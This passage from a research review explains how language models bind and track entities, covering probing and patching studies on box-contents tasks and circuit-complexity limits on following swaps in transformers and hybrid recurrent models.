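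Which mechanism matters more depends on word order. In "Box Q contains the coin", the label Q comes before "coin", so the activations at "coin" can include it, and the lexical mechanism can find them. In "the coin is in Box Q", the label comes too late for the activations at "coin" to include it. The model must use the later words to identify the coin as the target, then follow a pointer back to it. As this explanation predicts, the models relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its group, and mainly on the lexical one when it came last.

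Patching in a pointer to the ring gives the same answer as patching in the word "ring" itself, so the two are hard to distinguish. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second text so that its answer did not occur in the first, as if Box F now held a spoon. If the activations copied from the second text already contained the word, the model should answer "spoon". It did not when the activations came from the layer just before retrieval, but it did when they came from one layer later. The earlier activations must have contained a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the first text.

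To see how the three clues combine, they gave the i-th object in the list a score of

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R].

Order, label and pointer indicate the places i_P, i_L and i_R in the list. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ depends on the place in the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The label and pointer therefore support one object each, while order also gives some support to the objects near i_P. The weights w set the strength of each clue, and the weights for label and pointer vary with the place in the list.

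Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the formula to Gemma's answers on a task with 20 groups, then tested it on answers they had held back. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the formula scored 0.95. A rule that always chooses the exact place indicated by order scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all 20 objects as equally likely.

That comparison understates how useful order is. The exact rule gets no credit when the model chooses a neighbouring object, which is common in the middle. With the bell curve alone, the score was 0.69 to 0.84, depending on which member of a group the question asked for. Order still explains a large part of the model's behaviour. The main problem with the earlier account was the assumption that the model knows the order exactly.

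The same pattern held when Gur-Arieh and colleagues put smaller amounts of filler text between the groups. But with 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and order had almost no effect in the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this may help explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long texts. How many bindings a model can hold at once may also depend on its training data (discussed in a later section).

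### Reading statements from activations

If tags show which words belong together, researchers can use them to read whole statements from a model's activations. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt did this in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2025) for texts such as "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." Their *propositional probes* identify the words from the activations, then use the binding information to combine them into WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). For the boxes text, the equivalent would be In(coin, Q) and three similar statements.

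Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple templates with a limited set of properties, but the probes also worked on versions rewritten as short stories or translated into Spanish. They also studied three situations in which models give answers that don't fit the text: prompt injections (instructions planted in the input), backdoors (hidden triggers learned in training) and gender bias. In these situations, the probes still decoded statements that agreed with the text. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has failed to bind entities to their properties, because the model may have the right information and not use it.

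The probes assemble the decoded statements, which closely resemble conditions in discourse representation theory, such as chased(x, y), so we can't conclude from them that the model itself keeps a list of such conditions. The model may only tag individual words across the text and combine them when a query requires it.

### What pre-training provides

Feng and Steinhardt found binding identifiers in the base models Pythia and LLaMA, and the four-step circuit is present in Llama-7B before any fine-tuning. Next-token prediction is therefore enough to produce mechanisms for binding. These results don't show whether training on prose alone would be enough, since Pythia's training data included code. The evidence on lookbacks and mixed mechanisms is less direct because it comes from instruction-tuned models. Prakash and colleagues' fine-tuning results suggest that such models inherit many of their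 mechanisms from pre-training, but these results come only from versions of Llama-7B.

Tracking requires much more than binding. FLoat binds much better than Llama-7B, but it did not beat the random baseline on the non-trivial items in Kim and colleagues' study.

This may be because the circuit would still lead from Box Q to the coin even if the text later moved the coin to Box F, so the model must override or redirect the old link. For example, after two boxes swap contents, instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models seem to leave the original pairs in place and redirect the queried box's tag only when they retrieve the answer, according to *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models* (Oh and Demberg, 2026).

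## The view that models look up the answer instead of tracking changes

Tang and colleagues conclude that models look up the answer when they reach the query instead of keeping a running state. Their evidence comes mainly from the activations of three base models: Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. Most of the experiments prompted CodeLlama-13B with only the text to complete.

### What each method predicts

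In one of the paper's examples, Box 1 starts with a peach. The operations put a watch into Box 1, remove a jar from Box 2 and move an apple from Box 0 to Box 1. The query is "Box 1 contains the".

If a model tracks changes as it reads, its activations after the last operation should encode the contents of all seven boxes, because the query could name any of them. If it instead looks up the answer when queried, it should compute the contents of Box 1 only after the query names that box, and it need not represent the final contents of the other boxes.

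A model could also work through the operations in order, but only after it reaches the query. Its early layers might represent Box 1 as holding just the peach, later layers the peach and the watch, and the last layers all three objects. This would still be step-by-step tracking, though delayed, so Tang and colleagues tested for it separately.

### One box instead of seven

They trained linear probes on the activations at the final "the", separately for each layer. One set of 100 probes, one per object, predicted whether each object was in one of the seven boxes, and which one, or nowhere. Another set of 100 predicted only whether each object was in the queried box. Since most of the 100 objects don't occur in any given text, the scores below count only objects that the text mentions.

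| What the probes had to say | Accuracy, CodeLlama-13B | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Where each object is | below 0.3 | about 0.12 |
| Whether each object is in the queried box | near 0.9 | about 0.5 |

Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. Other probes predicted quite accurately which objects the text had mentioned. The activations therefore contained some information about the whole text, but it was not organised by box.

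The comparison with 0.5 makes the result for the queried box look stronger than it is. An object can be in only one of seven boxes. If the queries covered all boxes equally, a probe that always answered "no" would be right at least six times out of seven, or 86% of the time. (Leaving out empty boxes, as this version of the test does, lowers the figure somewhat.)

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy can be misleading here, and for some probes they also report recall and precision. Recall is the share of the objects in a box that the probe finds, and precision is the share of the objects it picks that really are there. For CodeLlama-13B, they compared probes at three places in the text:

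| Where the probe reads | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box number in an operation | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Box number in the query | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Final "the" | 89% | 63% | 57% |

These figures are better evidence for look-up than the original comparison. Accuracy is almost the same at the operations as at the final "the", but about seven in eight of the objects the probe picks at the operations are wrong. The probe can hardly read the contents even at the box number in the query, but it finds most of them two words later.

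### Earlier states do not appear in earlier layers

Tang and colleagues tested for delayed step-by-step tracking by training probes to read a box's earlier contents from the final "the". In the example, one set of probes would be trained to detect the peach alone, another the peach and the watch, and another all three objects. If the model applied one operation after another, the probes for earlier contents should work best in earlier layers.

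Accuracy for earlier contents peaked in about the same layers as accuracy for the final contents, but at a lower level. A probe can partly succeed at reading an earlier state just because that state shares an object with the final one, such as the peach in this example. The results were similar for boxes with different numbers of operations and for Llama-3.1-70B. The analysis used only items that the models had answered correctly, so confusion about the answer can't explain the results.

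Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that models trained specifically on sequences of swaps can learn to combine changes layer by layer. Tang and colleagues suspect that their own results differ because of the texts they used. Every operation in their test names the objects it affects, so a model can find the names directly and has less need to work out what a box held between operations. If so, the MoveContents variant, which moves a box's contents without naming them, would be a good place to look for step-by-step tracking.

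### Putting an object in works like binding

Tang and colleagues then studied the operations one at a time, starting with "Put the watch into Box 1". They used path patching to find the attention heads that lead the model to answer "watch", and compared them with those that lead it to answer "peach", an object in the opening description.

Both sets of heads follow the four-step pattern known from binding. They share a fair number of heads in the last two steps but very few in the first two. Yet when the researchers swapped the heads that link an object to its box within a sentence, the replacements worked well. Different heads seem to perform the same function for the two kinds of sentence.

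The model therefore treats a "put" sentence much like another line of the opening description, adding a new link without needing to revise an old one.

The model still has to collect both objects for its answer, and CodeLlama-13B is bad at this. In texts with one such operation, the first object it named was right 91% of the time, but its complete answer was right only 19% of the time. It usually listed only the original contents or only the new object.

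### A mark on the removed object

Removal is harder to study because the model succeeds by not naming the removed object. Tang and colleagues compared the scores the model gave to objects as the next word, with and without a removal sentence. The sentence removed the apple from the queried box in some texts and from a different box in others.

Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, perhaps because it made clearer that the next word should be an object. The removed object gained less than the others, so it fell in the ranking. It fell furthest when it was removed from the queried box, but it also fell when it was removed from another box.

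They propose that the model marks the object itself as removed, instead of marking that this object has left this box. "Remove the jar from Box 2" then makes the model less likely to name a jar in any box. The erasure experiments described earlier support this, since only the signal at the word "jar" affected the answer. Pushing the signal at the box number towards "still there" made no difference either. The box-number signal also weakened as the text grew longer, while the signal at the object stayed about the same.

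The standard boxes test can't reveal this flaw because it never has two objects of the same kind. If a jar is removed from Box 2 and not put in another box, no box contains a jar, so a model that suppresses the word "jar" for every box still answers correctly.

For a move, the model seems to combine the two operations, marking the object as removed and linking it to its new box. The new link must override the mark whenever the model correctly names an object that has moved, but it is unclear how. Tang and colleagues also could not trace how the mark reaches the final word. They tested whether it travels as a position in the list, as binding information does, but this accounted for only about 15% of cases.

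### Three situations in which the mark should cause mistakes

If removal works this way, models should fail in situations that the original test leaves out. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three:

- **Removal from the wrong box.** The pill is in Box 0 and the hat is in Box 3. An instruction removes the hat from Box 0, where there is no hat. Box 3 should still contain the hat.
- **The same kind of object in two boxes.** There is a pill in Box 0, and a jar and a pill in Box 3. After someone removes the pill from Box 0, Box 3 should still contain both objects.
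- **Putting an object back.** The apple is in Box 0 and the peach is in Box 1. Someone removes the peach and then puts it into Box 0, which should now contain both.

The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object, and how many of these failures the researchers repaired by erasing the mark in the one layer where this worked best.

| Situation | Failures, 13B | Failures, 70B | Repaired, 13B | Repaired, 70B |
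|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Same kind of object in two boxes | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Putting an object back | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The case with two pills is the most convincing. The text is clear, and a reader who follows it would not think that taking a pill out of one box empties the other. Erasing the mark brought the pill back in almost three quarters of the failures, so the mark probably caused most of them. Some could still be ordinary omissions, since CodeLlama-13B often leaves out objects anyway.

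Models fail most often when the instruction is to remove an item from the wrong box, but these failures are weaker evidence because the instruction makes no sense as written. A person might assume that the writer meant Box 3, where the only hat is, and conclude that the hat is gone.

The results for putting an object back count partly against the explanation. Llama-3.1-70B failed in only 1% of these texts, or about three of the 300, so its repair rate of 50% means very little. If it simply suppressed every removed object, it should have failed far more often. The later sentence must affect its answer, either because the model uses the order of the two operations or because the new link is strong enough to override the mark. CodeLlama-13B failed in most of these texts, and erasing the mark helped in only a quarter of its failures. Tang and colleagues think this is because the model also has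 to put the operations in the right order.

### Swapping the contents of two boxes

Oh and Demberg reached a similar conclusion about swaps. In their main example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. After the contents of R and S are swapped, the question is what Box R contains.

Suppose the model has given the three pairs the tags 1, 2 and 3. It could rewrite its record after the swap, so that R goes with the sock and S with the rabbit. Or it could leave the original pairs alone and remember only that the tags 1 and 2 have changed places:

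ρ(1) = 2, ρ(2) = 1, ρ(3) = 3.

When the query mentions Box R, the model converts its tag from 1 to ρ(1) = 2, then fetches the object that has had tag 2 since the start, which is the sock.

To tell these apart, they copied activations between texts that differed in one detail. The sock's identity reached the answer directly from where the text first mentions the sock. Information about the boxes mattered mainly from the swap sentence onwards. If the model had rewritten its record, we would expect the sock's identity to reach the answer through the updated representation of Box R.

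They also copied the activations at the full stop after the swap. This affected the model's answers about only one box, though it should have changed the answers about all of them if the model had a complete new record by then. Copying the activations at the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect and worked for every box. Some information about the swap is therefore available before the question, but the model applies it mainly when it retrieves the answer.

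Oh and Demberg then looked for the attention heads responsible, in four instruction-tuned models. They replaced the output of all other heads with averages and checked whether the right object still scored higher than the other candidates:

| Model | Heads kept | Accuracy with these heads | Full model | Same number of random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 38 of 672 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
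| Gemma 3, 12B | 83 of 768 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.38 |

With three boxes, guessing would give 0.33, so the random heads contributed almost nothing. The table shows that a small set of heads accounts for most of each model's performance on the task. It doesn't show when those heads work out the answer, because a small set of heads could also keep track of the boxes' contents as they change. The copying experiments provide the evidence for remapping at the query.

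One group of heads in Gemma 2 seems to work as a pointer. The researchers took a second text, whose answer was in a different place, and copied only these heads' attention patterns from it into the model's run on the original text. The score of the object in that place rose by 6.79. In a control experiment, the score of a new object from the second text rose by only 0.26, so the heads had passed on a location rather than a word. The two Llama models appear to match tags in a somewhat different way.

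Most of these tests involved a single swap. The findings held with five boxes and a second swap added as a distraction, but a chain of dependent swaps would be harder. If R swaps with S and then S swaps with T, the model must apply two conversions in the right order, so looking up the answer becomes a step-by-step task again.

### Could the probes have missed a running state?

The best-known case of a linear probe missing stored information involves a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that non-linear probes could label each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations with up to 98.7% accuracy, while linear probes reached only about 75%.

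Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy. The model had stored the whole board in a simple form, but the earlier linear probes had used labels that didn't match it. A language model might similarly keep a record of the boxes that is organised differently from a list of objects and box numbers.

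The Othello model also shows that predicting the next token can lead a transformer to represent a complete state when the task requires it. Whether a move is legal can depend on discs all over the board. In a text about boxes, the next word rarely depends on the contents of all seven, so next-token training does less to encourage a complete record.

A more powerful probe would not settle whether the model tracks changes, because the probe might do the tracking itself. In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, Liu (2026) tried to read the locations of objects from Qwen2.5-7B after every sentence of simple stories in which people carry things between rooms. A linear probe was right 42.0% of the time. A decoder that could carry information from one sentence to the next, and had a built-in rule that objects move with whoever holds them, reached 98.1%. But it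 reached 98.5% when given only the raw word representations of each sentence, before the language model had processed them, so it could evidently track the objects without the language model's processing.

Liu also tested a non-linear probe that read each sentence's activations separately. Even with the built-in rule, it scored only 46.2%. This modestly supports Tang and colleagues. It suggests that Qwen2.5-7B doesn't have an easily readable running state either, and that the linear form of Tang and colleagues' probes may not be the main problem.

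Their evidence has another gap, because they looked for up-to-date box contents at the operations only in the last layer. Later words can't use what the last layer computes at an earlier word, since attention in each layer reads the output of the layer below. A useful running state would have to exist in lower layers, and it might no longer be readable in the last one. Their search for removal marks partly makes up for this. Probes at the box numbers could decode the removal in the current sentence, but were close to chance when they also had to decode the changes made in earlier sentences.

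### Weak models and no written steps

CodeLlama-13B tracks entities poorly, so its method may not be the one that better models use. Besides its trouble with added objects, it gave a fully correct answer for only 32% of texts with a single removal, so Tang and colleagues mostly analysed items where at least the first object it named was correct. Llama-3.1-70B is a much better tracker and showed the same pattern in the main probing experiments. However, those experiments used the bare prompt, and the model does far worse with that than with a prompt that includes two examples.

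Tang and colleagues suggest that examples in the prompt may also change how CodeLlama-13B tracks entities. Without examples, a removal suppressed objects in neighbouring boxes more than those in boxes further away, but this effect largely disappeared with two examples. The suppression of removed objects across boxes was more robust, appearing in most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models they checked, with and without examples.

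They also argue that training on code is probably not the cause, because they found the effect in Mistral-7B and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which they describe as not pre-trained on code. That description is doubtful for Llama 2, which Kim and colleagues cite as a general-purpose model whose training data included code.

All these models had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought. A model that writes a chain of thought can list the contents of every box after each operation and then read its own list. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, describe this as turning a representation from deep in the network into words that the model can take as input again. The written list is a running state, even if the activations never contain one. Tang and colleagues suggest that chain of thought also helps because the model has to rely on its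 marks over shorter stretches of text. Tang and colleagues' conclusion therefore doesn't extend to models that reason in writing before they answer, as many current systems do.

This view may not extend to ordinary stories either. Drożdż and Heilbron say that their tests can't identify the method a model uses, and they leave open whether the mechanisms found in structured tasks also operate in more natural texts.

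### Does correct look-up count as tracking?

Some definitions rule it out. Drożdż and Heilbron describe tracking as "maintaining and updating representations" while a story unfolds. By that definition, a model could pass all their tests and still not track anything, if it works out where the key is only when asked. Mozer and colleagues likewise call retrieving earlier information "conceptually distinct" from maintaining a state that changes. For them, tracking means computing each state from the one before:

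sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ),

where xₜ is the latest input.

They illustrate the danger with a guessing game in which Gemini 3 was supposed to think of a number and tell the user whether it was higher or lower than each guess. It answered "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70. The model clearly failed to keep track, but this is not a good argument against look-up, because the earlier answer was still in the conversation and looking it up accurately would have prevented the contradiction.

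A better argument for a running state is that it makes every answer immediately available, which is why Tang and colleagues find such a state appealing. A model that looks up the answer has to gather the information again for each question, and it may not detect a change that no question covers.

On the other side, the two methods can give identical answers. Mozer and colleagues note that for some kinds of update, a model can replace the whole sequence of steps with a single function of the starting state and all the inputs:

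sₜ = g(s₀, x₁, …, xₜ).

If g gives the right state for every text, it seems arbitrary to deny that the model tracks entities just because it skips the states in between. Similarly, someone who adds up a day's deposits and withdrawals all at once knows the balance as well as someone who updates it after each one.

People also put off work until they need the result. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) models how people plan a route through a maze. In the model, people add an obstacle to their mental picture only when the imagined route approaches it. In two experiments where people had to uncover obstacles with a mouse, the model's predictions correlated with their choices at 0.88 and 0.95. A rival model, in which people choose the most useful simplified picture of the maze, reached 0.65 and 0.74. The maze stayed available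 throughout, much as the text does for a transformer, so the comparison with transformers doesn't apply to someone who has to remember a story.

Readers who rely on memory can also retain old information after an update. According to *Can illustrating updated information help prevent the activation of outdated information?*, someone who reads that Terry plans to buy an oboe but then buys a cello may keep both instruments in memory, and the more active one is more likely to guide later recall. This resembles a model in which an old link and a removal mark compete. But readers connect the cello with the oboe when they reach the new sentence, before any question is asked.

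The models also do some of the work before the query. They mark the jar as removed when they process the removal sentence, and they already have some information about a swap. They combine this information when they process the query.

Whether look-up counts as tracking depends less on when the model combines the annotations than on whether it combines them correctly. If tracking means giving the right state after the operations, correct look-up qualifies. A rule that suppresses the word "pill" everywhere does not, even though it gets a perfect score on the standard test, because it ignores which box the pill came from. CodeLlama-13B's handling of removals mostly fails by this standard. Llama-3.1-70B comes closer, but it still omits the second pill in about a quarter of cases.

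## The view that the architecture sets the limit

Lookup works well when one sentence gives the key's current place. Finding the key after a series of swaps is harder, because the effect of each swap depends on where the earlier ones left things. According to a line of theoretical work, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot follow arbitrarily long series of this kind, whatever text it was trained on, including code. Training would then determine only how close a model gets to that limit.

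### Swapping three objects

Suppose three objects stand in a row, ABC. Someone swaps the first two, then the last two, then the first two again:

ABC → BAC → BCA → CBA.

The order of the swaps matters. Swapping the first two objects of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, but making the same swaps in reverse order gives CAB. A model therefore can't find the answer just by counting how often each kind of swap occurs.

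A model could apply one swap per layer, but a model with 32 layers would then fail on any series longer than 32 swaps. A faster method is to combine swaps before applying them. For example, swapping the first two of three objects and then the last two always moves the first object to the end. If ABC goes through this pair of swaps twice, applying the four swaps one at a time gives BAC, BCA, CBA and then CAB. Moving the first object to the end twice also gives CAB, in two steps instead of four.

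A model can combine the swaps into pairs all at the same time, then combine the pairs into fours and the fours into eights. A series of n changes takes about log₂ n rounds, so four swaps take two rounds and 1,000 swaps take ten. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the series, but the number of layers is fixed, so this method also fails at some length.

With three objects, a shortcut works for any number of swaps. After an even number of swaps, the order must be ABC, BCA or CAB, and after an odd number it must be BAC, ACB or CBA. Counting the swaps therefore narrows the answer to three orders, and a second count, of how far the row has rotated, picks out one of them. Li and colleagues explain in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) that a fixed number of parallel steps is enough for both counts.

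### Why five objects are harder

Theorists study such limits with *circuits*, networks of simple gates arranged in layers. Two classes of problems are important here:

- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, however long the input is. Some of the gates check whether at least k of their inputs are 1, which makes counting easy. The number of gates can grow with the input, but no faster than some fixed power of its length.
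- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Combining changes in pairs is a method of this kind.

Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most theorists believe that NC¹ contains further problems, but nobody has proved it.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, explain what this implies for tracking by combining two earlier results. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, even if the precision of its numbers grows slowly with the length of the input. A theorem that David Barrington published in the 1980s shows that finding the result of a long series of rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, because every other problem in the class can be converted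 into it.

If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, as most theorists believe, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the five-object problem at every length. If one could, TC⁰ would contain everything in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same.

The argument covers every possible setting of the model's parameters, so it does not depend on the training data. But the conclusion applies only to a model that must answer immediately and be right on every series of every length. A model that fails on some series could still be right most of the time.

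Merrill and colleagues give an example that reads like an ordinary story. Alice, Bob, Carl, Dan and Emma each have a coin, and all but Carl's are dimes. They trade in pairs. Working out who has the coin that isn't a dime after any number of trades is as hard as the five-object problem.

The same paper points out that the standard boxes test is easier in this sense. The test's operations name the objects they move, so an object's new location doesn't depend on its previous one.

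Kim and Schuster's MoveContents variant can be as hard as the coin story, at least if the number of operations is unlimited. Three operations can swap the contents of two boxes if a third box is empty. For example, the contents of Box 1 can go into an empty Box 6, then those of Box 2 into Box 1, and then those of Box 6 into Box 2. Six boxes can therefore represent any series of swaps of five objects. The test stops after 12 operations, enough for only four such swaps.

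### How many changes fit into a fixed number of layers

The argument is about series that grow without limit, so it has little bearing on seven boxes and twelve operations. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, worked out how many layers are enough for a series of a given length. For any problem with a fixed, finite set of states, they show how to construct a transformer that handles n changes with

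4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. Twelve changes take 4 × 4 + 5 = 21 layers. The smaller Llama 3.1 model has 32 layers, and the one with 70 billion parameters has 80.

Merrill and Sabharwal put the longest series of changes a model can track at 107 for 32 layers and about 440,000 for 80 layers. These figures omit the rounding in their formula, which would reduce them to 64 and about 262,000. Twelve operations are well within all of these limits.

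This only shows that suitable parameters exist, and training might not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million series of rearrangements of five objects. For each model, they recorded the longest series on which it was at least 95% accurate. The best models at each depth roughly followed

number of layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8.

By this formula, 6 layers are enough for about 23 changes and 24 layers for about 310. Doubling the number of changes requires about five more layers. Doubling the width of a 6-layer model helped much less, adding only about seven changes.

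These models had trained only on this task, whereas a language model also has to interpret sentences and find the relevant entities. Still, when a language model with dozens of layers fails after three or four operations on a box, it probably hasn't learned a method that makes good use of its layers. It is unlikely to have reached the theoretical limit.

Other experiments also suggest that what transformers learn falls short of what they could do. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal trained transformers on a problem that is known to be in TC⁰ but in which order matters. The models still needed more layers for longer series, as they did on the five-object problem. Perhaps transformers can't solve every problem in TC⁰, or perhaps they can but rarely learn the solution in training.

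*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) argues more generally that results about what transformers can compute don't explain which tasks they can extend to longer inputs. In one example, two tasks with very similar structures differ sharply in how well transformers generalize to longer inputs.

### Two methods that trained models learn

Li and colleagues examined how transformers follow rearrangements in practice. They generated a million series of 100 rearrangements each, for three objects and for five, and trained models to give the order of the objects after each rearrangement. Most of their experiments started with a 160-million-parameter Pythia model pre-trained on the Pile.

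The trained models used one of two methods. In the *associative* method, a model combines neighbouring changes, then combines the results, as in the example with four swaps. After layer l, the activations at change t represent the combined effect of the last 2ˡ changes:

r(t, l) = r(t − 2ˡ⁻¹, l − 1) · r(t, l − 1),

where the dot means applying the left-hand effect first. Seven layers of this kind are enough for 100 changes.

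Any rearrangement can be broken down into swaps. In the *parity-associative* method, a model first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. After the three swaps that lead from ABC to CBA, the total is odd, so the order must be BAC, ACB or CBA. The model then combines changes in pairs to find out which of the three is right.

To tell the methods apart, Li and colleagues used activation patching. They took two series that differed only in the first change and copied the activations for the beginning of one series into the model's run on the other. In the associative models, information about the first change moved in increasingly long jumps. At deeper layers, they had to copy a longer stretch before the model gave the answer for the series the activations came from.

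In the parity-associative models, copying some stretches of activations restored only part of the answer. The model output an order with the wrong parity, such as BCA when the number of swaps was odd. The parity had already reached the end of the series in an early layer, so copying activations from earlier positions in a later layer could no longer change it.

Two other tests agreed with the patching results:

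- Linear probes could read whether the count was odd or even from early layers of the parity-associative models. In the associative models, they could read it only from the last layer or not at all.
- On series longer than those in training, the parity-associative models still got the odd-or-even part right after they had begun to get the full order wrong. The associative models began to fail on both at the same length.

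Li and colleagues point out that a model could produce these patterns without using exactly the method described, so the results are better for ruling methods out. They found no evidence that models apply one change at a time, and no model appeared to use the complete shortcut that exists for three objects.

Model size had little influence on which method a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods, with or without pre-training, and changing the order of the training data could switch a model from one method to the other. Pythia models tended to learn the associative method if pre-trained and the parity-associative method if they started from random parameters.

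Li and colleagues could also steer which method a model learned. Training a model first to say whether the count was odd or even led it to the parity-associative method, even if it was a pre-trained Pythia model. Training it first to predict the next symbol in artificial documents where some symbols tended to occur together led it to the associative method, while random documents had no such effect. The artificial documents didn't involve any tracking, so next-token prediction can apparently prepare a model for tracking without giving it practice at tracking.

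The associative models handled longer series better, so pre-training gave Pythia an advantage. But both kinds of model became much less accurate when the series were slightly longer than those they had trained on.

This is a third possibility, besides updating a record after each change and looking up the answer at the query. However, these models had to output the order after every change, which encouraged computing it at each step, and a model reading about boxes has no such requirement. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use either method for ordinary text. Tang and colleagues found that pre-trained models gather the contents of a box at the query.

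### Models that carry a state forward

A *recurrent* network reads a text one token at a time and updates a running state of fixed size. In experiments by Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, a single-layer recurrent network learned the five-object problem at every length they tried. Traditional recurrent networks are slower to train than transformers, because they must process each training text in order, while a transformer can process all the positions at once.

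Newer *linear* recurrent networks use a simpler update that allows parallel training, but some of them lose the tracking advantage over transformers. In "The Illusion of State in State-Space Models", Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that two such designs, S4 and Mamba, can solve only problems in TC⁰, like transformers.

A later design, *Gated DeltaNet*, can represent swaps. Suppose its record contains two numbers, x and y. Leaving out some details, one possible update is

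(x, y) → (x − c(x − y)/2, y + c(x − y)/2),

where the model chooses c depending on the token. If c = 2, the result is (y, x), which is a swap. If c = 1, both numbers become their average, and the model can no longer tell which was which. The original design didn't allow values above 1. Researchers describe the extended version as having *negative eigenvalues*.

A recurrent layer's fixed-size record can't hold everything in a long text, but attention can retrieve any earlier word. *Hybrid* models combine the two kinds of layer. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that needs both. A program defines a long list of zeros and ones and five variables that each hold a position in the list. It then repeatedly swaps the variables' values, and the model must give the list entry at the position that one of the variables now holds. The paper proves that a hybrid can solve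 this task at any length, that a purely recurrent model can't, and that a transformer can't either if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

They then trained small models on such tasks. With swaps alone, the hybrid and the recurrent model remained almost perfect up to 128 updates, while the transformer's accuracy fell quickly. With c capped at 1, the recurrent model scored 22% at 128 updates, about as well as guessing among five values. On the combined task, only the hybrid with the larger range of c stayed almost perfect.

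Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a full-scale test, closely matches Olmo 3 7B except that Gated DeltaNet replaces three quarters of the attention layers. It reached the same score as Olmo 3 7B on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. MMLU mostly doesn't test tracking, so this large saving is only weak evidence that better tracking was the reason.

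Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, examined which tokens the hybrid predicts better than Olmo 3. In prose, the hybrid gave the correct next token about 4% more probability than Olmo 3 did when that token belonged to a content word, such as a noun or verb, and about 2% more when it belonged to a function word, such as "the". The advantage almost disappeared when the text repeated a long earlier phrase. Li and Merrill suggest that the recurrent layers may help the model follow the state of the discourse, but say they don't know.

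They also ran what they call an entity-tracking test. The text describes two people with different attributes, followed by 32 to 1,024 tokens of filler and a question about which person has one of the attributes. At every filler length, the hybrid scored above the 50% expected from guessing, but the transformer scored below 50% at intermediate lengths.

Nothing changes in these texts, so the test measures binding over a distance, not tracking. The argument about swaps doesn't predict the transformer's failure, because attention only has to find one earlier sentence. A score below 50% suggests that the transformer favoured the wrong name, since a model that had lost the information would be right about half the time. Distance alone doesn't explain the failure either, because the transformer did better than the hybrid at every distance when the task was to close a bracket opened earlier.

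*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) compared the same two models on series with real changes. Its benchmark, StateBench, contains series of 8 to 64,000 variable updates. When each update replaced a value with a new one given in the text, both models were right about 90% of the time at best. When some updates swapped two variables, neither model did better than chance at any length.

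In theory, Olmo Hybrid could follow any number of swaps, and a 32-layer transformer could follow eight. Their failure on the shortest series of swaps is therefore due to what they learned, not to a limit of their architectures.

Architecture made more difference when the researchers trained small models directly on StateBench. Gated DeltaNet models with negative eigenvalues learned to follow swaps in series of up to 256 updates, the longest in their training data, and stayed accurate up to roughly ten times that length. Transformers of the same size didn't fully learn the swaps even at the training lengths.

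### Writing out the steps

A transformer can also get around the limit by writing a chain of thought. In the example with three objects, it could write "BAC", then "BCA", then "CBA", so that each step requires only one swap. The fixed number of layers then limits the computation in each step, but not in the whole series.

The number of written steps has to grow with the length of the series. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can still solve only problems in TC⁰ if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. Writing the new order after every change is enough, but it makes the chain of thought as long as the series.

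Chain of thought also helps in practice, as it did for the larger models in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*. But a model that has learned to write out short series of updates may fail on longer ones. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) trained models until they were perfect on series up to a certain length, then tested them on series of up to 100 updates. Models that wrote a chain of thought did worse on the longer series than models that carried a compact internal state forward as they read.

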